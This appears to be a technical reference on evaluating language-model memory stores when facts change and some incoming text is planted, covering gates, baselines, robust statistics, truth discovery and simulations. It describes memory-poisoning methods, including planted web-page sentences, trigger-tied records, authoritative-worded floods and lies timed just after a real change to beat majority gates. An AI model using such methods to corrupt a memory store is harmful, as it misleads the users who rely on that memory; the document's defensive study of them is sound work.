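# How to evaluate language models with memory when facts change and some observations are hostile

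## Memory written during use, and what a test of it must show

A language model with external memory is connected to a store of text records, which the system writes during use and consults in later conversations. Without a store, the model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. It has only its weights, the numbers fixed by training, and its context window, the text it can read at one time, which is cleared when the conversation ends. With a store, an assistant can look up a user's home city instead of asking again. In an example from Du's survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a coding assistant can avoid retrying on Monday a fix that crashed the build on Friday. Researchers usually call such a system an agent if it also acts, by calling software tools or reading web pages.

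What the system stores affects its later answers. Some stored facts will go out of date, because people move house and change jobs, and some incoming text comes from people trying to plant false records. An evaluation has to show both that the system updates its memory when facts change and that it keeps the false records out.

### From observation to answer

An *observation* is any text that reaches the system during use and that the system may store: a user's turn, the output of a tool, a web page, or a message from another agent. *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a system processes an observation. A search component, the *retriever*, returns the few stored records that best match the observation, at most eight in the paper's experiments. A *memory manager*, which is a language model in the paper's system, reads the observation and those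 records and chooses whether to add a record, update or delete a retrieved one, or change nothing. It also marks which records to show the answering model. The answering model sees only the observation and the marked records when it responds.

Their formula for the write is short. Let M be the store before the observation, R the set of retrieved records, and R′ the set that results from the manager's edits to R. The new store is

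(M \ R) ∪ R′

which means that every record outside R stays exactly as it was. A manager therefore cannot correct a record that the search did not bring up. If the retriever misses the old address, the store ends up holding two addresses, however good the manager's judgement.

Other accounts divide the cycle differently, but the differences are mostly in vocabulary. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) has formation, evolution and retrieval, while *Learning to Remember* (2026) starts from construction and adds a stage for evaluation and governance. The feedback loop that Du stresses matters more for testing. The system's decisions determine what it writes, and what it has written shapes its later decisions, so "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream".

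### One city, a true change and a planted one

Suppose that in January a user mentions living in Busan. The manager adds a record, "Lives in Busan", with its date and source. In June the user types "I moved to Seoul". The retriever returns the Busan record, and the manager should add a Seoul record and amend the old one to "Until June, lived in Busan". Zhao and colleagues keep the amended record because it is needed to answer later questions about the past. When the user asks for a nearby dentist in July, the model can then use Seoul as the location. If the manager had done nothing, the model would recommend a dentist in Busan. This is a *stale-fact error*: an answer that uses a value that was once true but has since been replaced.

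In August the user asks about a restaurant, the system fetches a web page, and somewhere on the page stands the sentence "The user has relocated to Daegu". Someone planted it. In the threat model of Zhao and colleagues the attacker cannot touch the store but does control text that the user did not write, such as web pages, search passages, tool outputs and pasted text. The right response is to keep that sentence out, though the opening hours on the same page may deserve a record. If the manager writes the sentence down, the July question gets a dentist in Daegu when the user asks it again in September. (An attack need not state a fact at all. It can also be an instruction about how to handle later requests.)

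The two sentences are hard to tell apart from their text alone. Each is newer than the stored record, contradicts it, and concerns the same attribute. The handbook chapter *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) credits Katsuno and Mendelzon, writing in 1991, with clarifying the distinction between *update*, where beliefs must change because the world has changed, and *revision*, where the world has not changed and new information completes or corrects a belief about it. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* adds that new evidence alone does not generally show which of the two has happened. With planted text there is a third possibility, that the record is still correct and the message is false. A memory manager should handle each case differently. If the user has moved, it should keep Busan as a past address. If the user never lived in Busan, it should delete the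 record. If the message is false, it should change nothing. The same words could fit all three cases, so the manager needs something besides the words to choose between them. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), a study of poisoned memories, makes a similar point, that telling a false assertion from a true one generally requires grounding outside the text under inspection.

One candidate is *provenance*, a record of where an observation came from, stored separately from the observation's content. It works in the example because the user typed the June sentence and the August one came from a web page.

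### Gates, baselines and two rates

A *gate* is a rule or model that decides whether an observation may change the memory. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, write the difference it makes in two lines. Let Δ be the change that the agent proposes. Then

without a gate: new memory = M ∪ Δ

with a gate: new memory = M ∪ G(Δ, core)

where G returns Δ if it does not contradict a protected set of core facts, and returns nothing if it does. Now put "Lives in Busan" among the core facts. The gate blocks Daegu, as it should, and it blocks Seoul too. Lam and colleagues acknowledge this; a user's change of address is their own example of what an over-strict gate may refuse, and they leave the remedy as an open problem. (Their framework is a conceptual design, without experiments.) Refusing Seoul is a *false rejection*: the gate turned away an observation that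 was true and that the system should have stored.

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) sorts defences by the stage at which they act. Some scan or score an observation before the system stores it, or accept observations only from verified sources. Others are not gates in this sense, because they leave the store alone and filter what the retriever returns, or check a record just before it affects a decision. A filter on retrieval may keep Daegu out of the answer, but the sentence remains in the store and will surface whenever the filter fails.

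To measure what a gate achieves, an experimenter needs the *ungated baseline*, which is the same system with the gate removed, so that it writes every observation. A common version is *last-write-wins*, in which the newest stated value replaces the old one. It gives the right answer for June but the wrong one for August. The experimenter also needs an *oracle gate*, which is given the true labels. It can't be deployed, but it shows the best result any gate could reach in that system.

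The difficulty of the gate's job depends on two rates. One is the rate of *world drift*, which is change in the true answer over time. This drift rate, h, is the chance that a fact changes between two observations of it, so it depends on how often the fact is observed as well as how often it changes. If a person moves about once in five years and mentions home once a month, h is roughly 1/60 for the city. If the same person mentions home once a year, h is nearer 1/5. Some changes are never stated. *GLOVE* (2026), which uses the term "environmental drift", includes a simulated shop where the correct reading of "warm color" switches from yellow to red while the instructions and screens stay the same. Only the reward reveals the change, so a gate that judges sentences cannot detect it.

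The *adversarial observation share*, written ε, is the fraction of arriving observations that an attacker controls. Neither the term nor the quantity it measures is standard yet. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) cites a "poison rate" of under 0.1% for AgentPoison, a well-known attack that plants records tied to a hidden trigger. *Utility Under Attack* counts its planted statements as 1.2% of the stored corpus. The share of stored records can be very different from the share of arrivals. Twelve planted records in a store of a thousand make up 1.2%, but if all twelve arrived among the last forty observations, ε over that stretch was 30%. A small share can still do a lot of harm, because the answering model sees only a handful of records, and a few well-aimed ones can take up all the places. In *Utility Under Attack*, the 1.2% removed two-thirds of the memory's value.

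The usual measure of harm is the *attack success rate*, the share of attacked cases in which the attack reaches a specified stage. Depending on the paper, that stage is storage, retrieval or the final answer. Zhao and colleagues count an attack as successful once a poisoned record is among those passed to the answering model, even if the answer is correct.

### Other things that go by the name of drift

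Papers about memory also use "drift" in two other senses. One is distortion through repeated summarising. Du calls this "summarization drift" and imagines a first-day instruction never to call the production database directly, which survives one round of compression but is gone by the third. Lam and colleagues call it "semantic drift". In their illustration, several rewrites turn a liking for mildly spicy food into a love of very spicy food, although the user's taste has not changed.

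The other use of "drift" is for a change in the agent's behaviour. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes a financial analysis agent whose reports gradually shift from the language of risk to the language of opportunity, though the paper's 342 cases are projections, not observations. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use "memory drift" for a change in an agent's behaviour caused by an adversarial or misleading record. *MemEvoBench* (2026) uses "memory misevolution" for a gradual shift under repeated misleading information. Drift does not require an attacker. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, study how a model's stated beliefs change as text accumulates in its context. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), their account of that work, reports such changes without hostile prompts or any change to the weights.

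A good score on one of these can hide a bad score on another. A store that never changes isn't distorted by summarising, but it fails completely once the facts change. Lam and colleagues define semantic drift as one minus the similarity between the memory and the ground truth, with each represented as a vector, and suggest using a log of raw observations as a practical stand-in for the truth. But the log also contains the Daegu sentence, so a memory could match the log closely and still have the city wrong.

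### Opposite demands on one decision

The central difficulty is that a memory manager must write inputs that report real changes but not those that are attacks. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a benchmark with changes but no attacks rewards a manager that writes everything, while one with attacks but no changes rewards a manager that never alters a record. *MemPoison* (2026) ran a manager that never alters a record as a control. The manager blocked 100% of attacks but kept none of the harmless writes, and its accuracy after a legitimate update was 2.20%. It would have ranked first on attack success rate alone. This is why Zhao and colleagues score *evidence-conditioned accuracy* (ECA), which counts an answer only if it is correct and the selected records hold all the evidence it needs, up to date and free of attacks.

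A test that includes both real changes and attacks may still be inadequate, because a system could tell them apart by an incidental difference such as their source. Zhao and colleagues define a change as something that speakers report about themselves, and an attack as something that arrives in text the user did not write. A rule that accepted changes of address only from the user's own turns would separate the two by source alone, but it would miss a real move reported through a tool, such as a delivery service's confirmation of the new address. *Utility Under Attack* argues that a defence tested only where its signal lines up perfectly with the threat "has not been evaluated". A convincing test needs some true changes from doubtful sources and some false ones from sources that look reliable.

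### Why a test result expires

Developers normally train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay by Fazl Barez, explains that the evaluation describes what users get only because freezing keeps the released model identical to the tested one. If the system keeps learning from its users, it diverges from the tested model without anyone deciding that it should. Barez imagines a coding assistant that learns from users who push back when it refuses a request. Most of them have legitimate reasons, so it refuses less and less, and the original finding about refusals no longer describes it.

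The essay is about weights and expressly sets memory apart. An operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. (Learning by weight updates has its own gates, such as the one in Hoy and Celik's *STABLE* (2025), which scales down or rejects an update that causes too much forgetting.) But the argument about expiry applies wherever the learning is kept. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a position paper by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, including Barez, treats an external store as one level of continual learning, between the context window and the weights. It models the system's output to a question x as a draw from p(· | z, x), where z is the system's internal state. This state never changes in a frozen system, but it includes the store in a system that has one, so the same question can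 get a different answer next month even if no weight has changed. That is the purpose of memory when the user's city changes, but it also means that a safety test's result applies to the store as it was on the day of the test.

Barez's distinction holds only for how easily one can repair the damage, and even that is less reassuring than it sounds, because someone has to find the bad record first, and by then the manager may have copied its content into other records.

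Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, measured how an agent's violations change as its memory accumulates with no attacker present. They ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from one Enron employee's mailbox, dating from the period before the company's collapse. Cumulative violations, such as leaks of private information, rose both with and without memory because the mail itself was growing more sensitive, so plotting failures over time could not isolate the effect of memory. They therefore built the memory store from the first ℓ interactions, asked a fixed set of probe questions with writing to memory turned off, and repeated this for larger ℓ. Each time, they also ran the same model on the same questions with no memory. Violations traceable to memory still tended to rise with ℓ. The size of the effect is less certain, since one of the two question sets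 consisted of inputs that had already caused problems in a pilot. On the other set, chosen at random, the rates were lower but also rose. In tests of changing facts, accuracy can likewise fall over a long stream because the memory is decaying or because the later questions are harder, and evaluators need fixed probes to tell which.

Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that evaluators should study trajectories by running the system through long controlled histories and pausing its learning at intervals to test it. They admit that this method has limits, because stored content biases what the retriever returns and can reinforce itself, so small early differences may grow. One pair of diverging histories can demonstrate this sensitivity, but no number of histories that don't diverge can rule it out. A memory's test result therefore applies to a particular history, and it means little unless the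 experimenter states what arrived, in what order, how often the facts changed and how much of the stream was hostile.

Evidence of this sort begins with derivations, which use assumed values of h and ε to find the limits of what a write rule can achieve. Simulations run such rules on artificial streams without a full language-model system. Controlled experiments give real systems histories whose truth the experimenter knows. Some of these histories have changing facts and no attacker, some have planted text and fixed facts, and a few have both. How much these experiments prove depends on their controls and scoring errors. The last kind of evidence comes from dated records and deployed systems, where the changes and attackers are real but often nobody recorded what was true at the time.

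## What can be derived before running anything

Simple probability shows that the same gate can help in one setting and do harm in another. The example below is this reference's own arithmetic, not an experimental result, and it assumes values for the drift rate h and the adversarial observation share ε.

### Three reports out of five

At each time step, the fact first changes with probability h, always to a value it has never had before. Then one observation arrives. With probability ε it contains a false value, which is always the same one, and otherwise it contains the current value. Then someone asks the system for the fact.

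Last-write-wins repeats the latest observation, so it is right whenever that observation is honest. Its score is 1 − ε, whatever the drift rate.

The gate looks at the last five observations and answers only with a value that at least three of them state. If no value has three, it abstains, which counts as wrong. After a change, the older observations in the window still state the old value, so the gate can be right only once three honest reports have arrived since the change. Let a be the number of the last five observations made since the latest change. A change at the current step leaves a = 1, a change one step earlier leaves a = 2, and so on:

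P(a = j) = h(1 − h)^(j−1) for j = 1 to 4, and P(a = 5) = (1 − h)^4

The gate's score is then

Σ P(a = j) · P(Bin(j, 1 − ε) ≥ 3), summed over j

where Bin(j, 1 − ε) is the number of honest reports among j observations. Only j = 3, 4 and 5 contribute. With h = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, for instance, the terms are 0.0098 × 0.729, 0.0097 × 0.948 and 0.9606 × 0.991, which add up to 0.969.

An oracle gate admits every honest observation and no false one. It is wrong only if the fact has changed since the last honest report, so its score is (1 − ε)/(1 − ε(1 − h)). The table gives all three scores as percentages of correct answers.

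| h | ε | Ungated (last-write-wins) | Gated (three of five) | Oracle gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 100 | 98.0 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 90 | 96.9 | 99.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 70 | 81.4 | 99.6 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100 | 81.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 90 | 77.9 | 98.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 70 | 62.4 | 95.9 |

Whether the gate helps depends on the drift rate h. At ε = 0.1, the gate is about seven points better than no gate when h is 0.01, and twelve points worse when h is 0.1. Someone who tested only one of these drift rates would confidently pick the system that does worse at the other.

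With no attacker, the gate gets the first two steps after each change wrong, so its error rate is about 2h. The error rate of last-write-wins is ε. For small h, the gate therefore starts to do better when ε is a little above 2h. At h = 0.01, this happens at about 2.1%, and last-write-wins does better again above about 48%, where false reports are nearly a majority. When h exceeds about 6.4%, the gate does worse at every ε.

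For the person who moves about once every five years, the gate helps once ε exceeds roughly 3.5% if they mention their home once a month, but it never helps if they mention it once a year. Telling which case a real memory resembles requires measured rates, which have to come from dated records and deployed systems.

The score also doesn't show what kind of error each system makes. At h = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, last-write-wins gives the attacker's value in 10% of answers and the gate gives it in 0.9%. Someone who measured only attack success would report a reduction of more than 90% and miss the twelve-point drop in accuracy. The gate's added errors are outdated values and abstentions. Even with no attacker, the gate at h = 0.1 gives an outdated value 16.2% of the time and abstains another 2.8%.

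In this example, a better rule could narrow the gap between the gate and the oracle. True values never return and the false value never varies, so a gate could learn to block any value that reappears after being replaced. That rule would exploit how the example was built rather than any feature of real attacks. A benchmark that always plants the same false value lets systems use the same shortcut.

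### Why the first report cannot settle the matter

Picture two users whose stores both say "Lives in Busan". The sentence "The user has relocated to Daegu" reaches both systems, through the same kind of web page. One user really has moved. The other has not, and an attacker wrote the sentence. A gate that receives identical input in the two cases has to treat them alike. If it accepts such a sentence with probability p, it is right about the first user with probability p and about the second with probability 1 − p. Its false-rejection rate and its rate of writing the lie therefore add up to one. A more capable model cannot reduce that sum, because there is nothing in the input for it to be more capable about. (Many real attacks are clumsier than this, and a filter on wording can catch those.)

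What the gate can do is bet on the likelier case. Suppose the stored city was right one step ago and an observation now names a city the system has not seen before. Either the user has moved and the report is honest, or the report is an attack. The probability that the move is real is

h(1 − ε) / (h(1 − ε) + ε)

With h = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this probability is 8%, so refusing is clearly the better choice. When both are 0.1, it is 47%. In general, the two explanations are about equally likely when ε is close to h.

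If the attacker's reports arrive independently and always name the same city, each further report of the new city multiplies the odds of a real move by (1 − h)(1 − ε)/ε. That factor is about 8.9 at h = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, so the 8% becomes 45% after a second report and 88% after a third. This is an argument for a rule like three of five, but only if the reports are independent. If the second and third pages copied the first, the probability stays near 8%.

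Copying of this kind is common and has its own research literature. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, cites the premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines as false reports that spread across many sources.

Provenance also helps by giving each channel its own ε. If only one in a thousand of the user's own turns is hostile, the same first report, typed by the user, has a 91% chance of being true at h = 0.01, so the gate should now accept it. This still depends on the channel's low ε, which no longer holds if an attacker gets into the user's account.

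### Contamination and the limit at one half

Statisticians have worked on the attacker's side of this problem since the 1960s. Peter Huber's contamination model describes a data set in which most points come from a well-behaved distribution G and a share ε comes from some unknown distribution Q:

F = (1 − ε)G + εQ

The points are independent draws, and the task is to estimate the centre of G. In the simplest version, G is a normal distribution and ε is known. For symmetric contamination and large samples, Huber found the estimator with the smallest worst-case variance within a broad class. It treats points near the centre as an ordinary average does and limits the influence of distant points, more tightly when ε is larger.

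A cruder measure is the *breakdown point*, the largest share of bad data points an estimator can tolerate before an adversary can push the estimate as far as they like. If nine thermometers read 20 degrees and one reads 1,000, the mean is 118 but the median is still 20. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, gives the mean a breakdown point of zero and the median one just under a half. The median's is the highest possible for a translation-invariant estimator, meaning one where adding a constant to every data point adds the same constant to the estimate. Loh also calls the breakdown point "a very rough notion", which seems fair, since far less bad data can be enough to make an estimate badly wrong.

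Davies and Gather (2005), who study upper bounds of this kind for estimators that respect such symmetries, trace the idea to Frank Hampel's work of 1968. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, shows that many estimators besides the median can attain one half. His result covers those that minimise a symmetric penalty summed over all the data points, provided that the pull of a single point is bounded and never weakens with distance.

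Cities have no median, so the nearest equivalent is a majority vote, and the one-half limit still applies. Suppose sixty reports say Daegu and forty say Busan. The sixty may be honest and the forty planted, or the reverse. A rule that weights every report equally and uses no prior over cities must give the same answer in both cases. A majority vote returns Daegu, which is wrong in the second case. When more than half the reports are planted, an unweighted vote does worse than simply taking the latest report. At ε = 0.6 in the worked example, last-write-wins returns the attacker's value 60% of the time, while the three-of-five gate returns it 68% of the time.

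The threshold of one half applies to coordinated lies. If the sixty planted reports were split evenly among six cities, Busan would win with forty reports to ten for each false city. Attackers who want to plant a particular false belief will naturally coordinate, so one half is the threshold to plan for.

Drift lowers the number of lies the gate can withstand, because honest reports from before the change now count towards the wrong answer. In the worked example, the gate can withstand two lies when all five observations in the window are current, one when four are current, and none when three are. It is weakest just after a real change, so an attacker who knows when someone is moving house can time their lies for that moment.

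### Following a target that moves

The contamination model has an adversary and a fixed truth. Research on online prediction takes up the other half, in which the best answer changes. In *prediction with expert advice*, an algorithm sees the forecasts of n "experts" at each trial, makes its own forecast, and then learns the outcome and pays a loss for its error. The experts can be any sources or rules. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, compare the algorithm with a strong rival, someone who looks back over the whole sequence, cuts it into k + 1 segments and picks the best expert for each. Over ℓ trials, their algorithm's extra loss is at most of the order of

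k log n + k log(ℓ/k)

The first term is roughly the extra loss from not knowing which expert to switch to, and the second is the extra loss from not knowing when to switch. The paper also gives an algorithm for the case where the loss on each trial is at most one. Its bound replaces the length of the sequence with the loss of the best segmentation, so a long stretch in which the best segmentation has no loss doesn't increase the bound.

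The Fixed Share method keeps one weight per expert. After each trial, it lowers the weights of the experts that did badly, then moves a small share α of every expert's weight to the others. Without that last step, an expert with a long bad record would have too little weight to recover quickly when it became the best. The share α acts as an assumed switching rate, much like h.

*A Closer Look at Adaptive Regret* (Adamskiy, 2014) gives the bound with its constants, so it can be calculated for specific cases. For ten experts, a thousand trials and logarithmic loss, the extra loss is at most about 80 if the best expert changes ten times (α = 0.01) and about 547 if it changes a hundred times (α = 0.1). Per trial, those limits are about 0.08 and 0.55, compared with a loss of 2.3 for a blind guess among ten options. Frequent change can therefore add substantial loss even for an algorithm that handles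 it well.

The guarantee is attractive for memory because it compares losses on the sequence that actually occurred, without assuming that honest errors follow some distribution. But the algorithm receives the true outcome after every trial, and a memory manager usually doesn't find out, for example, whether the user really lives in Seoul. If it scores its sources against the next observation instead, the bound still holds, but it guarantees good prediction of the observations, including the attacker's, rather than of the facts.

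### Estimating whom to trust

*Truth discovery*, a branch of database research, tries to do without the revealed outcome. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes the field's starting point as several sources giving conflicting information about the same object. The methods estimate the reliability of the sources and the true values together. They rate sources as more reliable when they agree with the estimated truth, and values as more credible when reliable sources state them.

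Some of this work allows facts to change over time. In *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava give each source three ratings. Coverage is the share of real changes the source captures, exactness is how rarely it introduces a wrong value, and freshness is how quickly it captures a change. Separate ratings are useful because a slow source and a careless one can look equally inaccurate on any given day, but the slow source's report that a business has closed or moved is good evidence when it arrives.

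A test of the method used data on Manhattan restaurants from 12 websites, crawled once a week for eight weeks in early 2009. The crawls found 467 restaurants that at least one site had listed and then removed or marked as closed. Phone calls to all 467 showed that 280 had closed. Counting every removal as a closure found all 280, but only 60% of the restaurants counted as closed had closed. Counting a removal only when two sites agreed raised that figure to 94% but found just 34% of the closures. With the full model, which weighs the sources by quality and discounts suspected copies, 86% of the restaurants counted as closed had closed, and the model found 87% of the closures.

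The two-site rule is a gate, and it scored lower than believing every report on the F-measure, which combines precision and recall (0.50 against 0.75). The high-drift rows of the worked example show the same pattern, but this result comes from real data with no attacker. Most restaurants appeared on only a few sites, so a second report often came late or never. A personal memory is likely to have the same difficulty, since most facts about a user reach it through one or two channels.

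The treatment of copying comes closest to dealing with an attack. The model assumes that an independent source with exactness E gives any particular wrong value with probability (1 − E)/m, where m is the number of possible wrong values. With E = 0.95 and m = 100, two independent sources would both give the same specific wrong value about once in four million cases, so shared mistakes are strong evidence of copying. The algorithm needs an estimate of the truth to recognise a shared mistake, so it alternates between estimating the truth and estimating which sources copy which. The paper leaves open whether this always converges. If planted reports dominate the first rounds, the honest sources will appear to be mistaken.

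Dong and colleagues also note that a copier that is not copying at a given moment behaves just like an independent source. Their model uses the sources' histories to tell them apart. A hostile source that has behaved well so far similarly looks like an honest one, but its history may contain no evidence against it until the one occasion that matters.

For numerical facts, Li, Li and colleagues propose a simpler method in *On the Discovery of Evolving Truth*. They estimate a value as a weighted average of what the sources report, and they lower a source's weight as its squared errors accumulate. To handle change, they include the previous estimate in the average as an extra source with weight λ, which dampens sudden movements. They also gradually discount old errors, so that a source's weight can follow its recent accuracy.

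On stock data from 55 sources, the full method had an average error of 0.148, against 0.840 for the best competing method. Nearly all of the gain came from λ, which sets how strongly the method resists change. Adding λ alone cut the error from 0.932 to 0.156, while fading old errors alone barely helped. The competing methods treated each day as a separate problem, so part of the gain over them comes from using yesterday's answer at all. On the flight data, raising λ made the average error worse but improved the root-mean-square error, which penalises large errors more heavily. Resisting change caused many small errors and prevented a few large ones, so the best value of λ depended on the metric.

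Li and colleagues prove that the weights converge to the true reliabilities, with an error that shrinks like one over the square root of the number of time steps. The proof assumes the true values are known, and the model assumes each source's errors are normally distributed around zero. It also assumes the truth changes smoothly, which is reasonable for temperatures but not for home cities. In the earlier example, a rule that penalized large jumps would reject the true move and accept the planted one, because Daegu is much nearer to Busan than Seoul is.

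### Assumptions that text memories break

The most important assumption is that errors are independent, or at least cancel out. *Black-Mamba* (Soriano, Tonellotto and Gotta, 2026) shows how much a gate can gain from this assumption in a recent forecasting model. The model adds up its surprise at each new data point, lets old surprise decay by a factor λ per step (unrelated to the λ above), and updates its memory only when the total passes a threshold. With λ = 0.9, a steady surprise builds up to ten times its single-step size, while the spread of random noise grows only 2.3 times. If the threshold is seven times the largest possible single shock, the paper's bound on false alarms puts the probability that noise alone triggers an update at any given step below 1%.

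That bound requires noise that averages to zero, and a repeated lie does not. If each repetition causes the maximum surprise, twelve in a row will pass the threshold. Twelve honest reports of a real change will too, and the accumulator cannot distinguish the two cases. Even without an attacker, waiting usually reduced accuracy slightly on the paper's synthetic streams with real drift. Updating at every step gave about 0.3% lower squared error on average.

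Memory systems that store probabilities have the same weakness. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a memory with one value per fact changes too easily. If it wrongly records that a tool has failed and later corrects this, the next temporary error flips it back. The paper's system instead keeps several candidate values, each with a probability p. An observation that supports a candidate with strength Δ raises its p to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), up to a limit of 0.99. This formula treats each observation as separate evidence. If p starts at 0.5 and Δ is always 0.5, six more copies of the same sentence raise p to the limit, whoever wrote them.

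The next assumption that fails is that the possible values are known. A restaurant is either open or closed, and Dong and colleagues could set m to 100 in their experiments. But Liao and colleagues point out that the possible values of a fact in an agent's memory are open-ended and grow as new candidates appear, so a probability distribution over all of them is hard even to define. Without a list of alternatives, m has no clear meaning, and the calculation behind the argument that shared mistakes reveal copying can't be done. Text also makes votes harder to count. A system may treat "moved to Seoul", "now based in Gangnam" and "left Busan" as three votes for one value or as votes for three different values, depending on how it reads them.

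The last assumption is that false reports make up a fixed share ε of the stream and are spread evenly over it, but attackers choose their timing. In the worked example with no drift and ε = 0.1, false reports that arrive at random get past the three-of-five gate 0.9% of the time. If the attacker instead sends three in a row and then waits for twenty-seven honest observations, the share is still 10%, but false reports are a majority of the window for three steps after each burst begins to fill it. The gate then gives the false answer 10% of the time, as often as a system with no gate. An attacker who can also send more reports for a while, as in the floods that simulations reproduce, can keep that majority for as long as the flood lasts.

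## Simulations without a full language-model system

The kind of algebra used so far works only while the assumptions stay simple. With a simulation, the experimenter can add several sources, irregular timing or fading memories and count the outcomes. The program stores a fact, such as a user's city, as a plain value, and a script changes that value at chosen steps. Other scripts produce observations, some honest and some false. An update rule uses these observations to produce an answer, which the program compares with the stored value. The purest version uses no language model, so there can be no errors from misreading a sentence or failing to retrieve a record.

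In a simulation, the program sets the facts, so the experimenter knows them exactly. Runs take almost no compute, so an experimenter can cover a whole grid of drift rates and shares of hostile observations instead of the two or three settings that a budget for model calls allows. If two runs differ only in the update rule, any difference in their scores is due to that rule.

### A memory that stores probabilities

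Nous is the memory system in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, a single-author preprint. For each attribute of a person or thing, it stores a probability for every candidate value. When an observation with reliability r arrives, Nous multiplies the probability of the reported value by r and the probability of every other value by (1 − r)/(n − 1), where n is the number of candidate values. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

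Suppose the store gives Busan 95% and Seoul 5%. A report of Seoul with r = 0.9 raises Seoul to 32%, and a second one raises it to 81%. With r = 0.99, a single report raises it to 84%. A report of Seoul with r = 0.5 changes nothing, and one with r below 0.5 makes Seoul less probable.

In the first test, which used no language model, a program gave each rule sequences of values for one attribute, with a reliability for each value, and scored whether the rule named the current true value. When every observation had the same reliability, Nous scored 67.1, against 73.5 for last-write-wins. When the reliabilities reflected how trustworthy each source was, Nous scored 100, against 74.3 for last-write-wins and 48.2 for a rule that picks the most frequent value.

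The formula was the same in both runs, so the gain came from the reliabilities. With a constant r, the update favours whatever has been repeated or said recently, however doubtful its source. The result supports the claim that this kind of memory helps if it has information about which observations to trust. In the simulation, that information came from the script that wrote the observations.

### The same rule with a language model in the loop

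The preprint also tests the update on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long two-person conversations followed by questions. In this test, a language model extracts the facts and writes the answers. On three conversations with 385 questions, replacing the belief update with last-write-wins raised the score given by a model acting as judge from 69.62 to 72.46. Word overlap with the reference answers, a much stricter measure, was nearly unchanged, going from 36.77 to 36.27. Keeping a list of every value an attribute has ever had helped more than the belief update did. Without that list, the judge's score fell to 66.58.

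The author attributes the result to LoCoMo seldom containing contradictory or unreliable statements, so that keeping the latest value is usually enough. But the extraction step also gave every observation the same reliability, which had already made the update useless in the simulation. The ablation can't separate these two causes, but it does show that a mechanism that adds 26 points in a simulator can make no difference on conversations that weren't designed for it.

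A further test included both missing elements. In each of its 60 scenarios, a series of statements, some of them false, describes a changing attribute. A language model estimates each statement's reliability from its wording. "Maybe" and "I think" lower the estimate, and "confirmed" raises it. The estimates averaged 0.95 for confident statements and 0.23 for hedged ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

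| Scenario type | Nous with estimated reliability | Language model reading all statements | Last-write-wins | Most frequent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable fact, noisy reports | 100 | 75 | 42 | 100 |
| Sources of unequal reliability | 100 | 83 | 25 | 0 |
| Clean change | 100 | 100 | 100 | 83 |
| Recent change | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Confidence inverted | 0 | 17 | 42 | 50 |

In the last row, the true statement is hedged and the false one is confident. The author included this row as a case that Nous should lose, and Nous lost it every time. Nous's published average of 100, compared with 67 for last-write-wins and 90 for the language model, excludes this row. Weighting all five rows equally, Nous averages 80 and the language model 75. If such inverted cases made up more than about 38% of the stream, the language model would score higher.

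Leaving the row out of the average is defensible, since people who are sure of something are often right. But the scenario generator paired confidence with truth in the other four types, so the test cannot measure how often confident speakers are right in real speech. The sample is also small, apparently twelve scenarios a row, so one scenario changes a cell by about eight points. A second run with less obvious hedges, such as "last I checked", gave almost the same result, which suggests that the extractor recognises doubt rather than a few set phrases.

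### Fifty lies against four true reports

Someone who plants a false record can choose its wording. The author wrote lies in an authoritative style, such as "Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified", and the extractor gave them an average reliability of 0.96. Nous therefore sets r to the smaller of the trust assigned to the channel and the confidence of the wording, so confident phrasing can't raise r above the channel's trust.

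The flood test is again a pure simulation. Four trusted reports establish the true value. The attacker then sends 1, 3, 10 or 50 false reports through a channel with a trust level of 0.2. Each cell gives the attack success rate, which is the percentage of 400 trials in which the false value displaces the true one.

| Rule | 1 false report (20% of the total) | 3 (43%) | 10 (71%) | 50 (93%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
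| Last-write-wins | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Majority of all reports | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Belief update, trust from wording | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Belief update, trust capped by provenance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every cell is 0 or 100, so the 400 trials show little more than one trial would have. Last-write-wins fails after a single lie because the lie comes last, and one honest report afterwards would have corrected it. The majority rule starts to fail somewhere between 43% and 71%, which is consistent with the one-half limit. The capped rule still works beyond one half because it doesn't weight reports equally.

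The simulation's zeros follow from its formula. With two candidate values and a trust of 0.2, each lie multiplies the odds of the false value by 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, so fifty lies raise the probability the system assigns to the true value. The simulation confirms that the code matches the algebra, but the result depends on the assumption that the attacker's channel starts with low trust.

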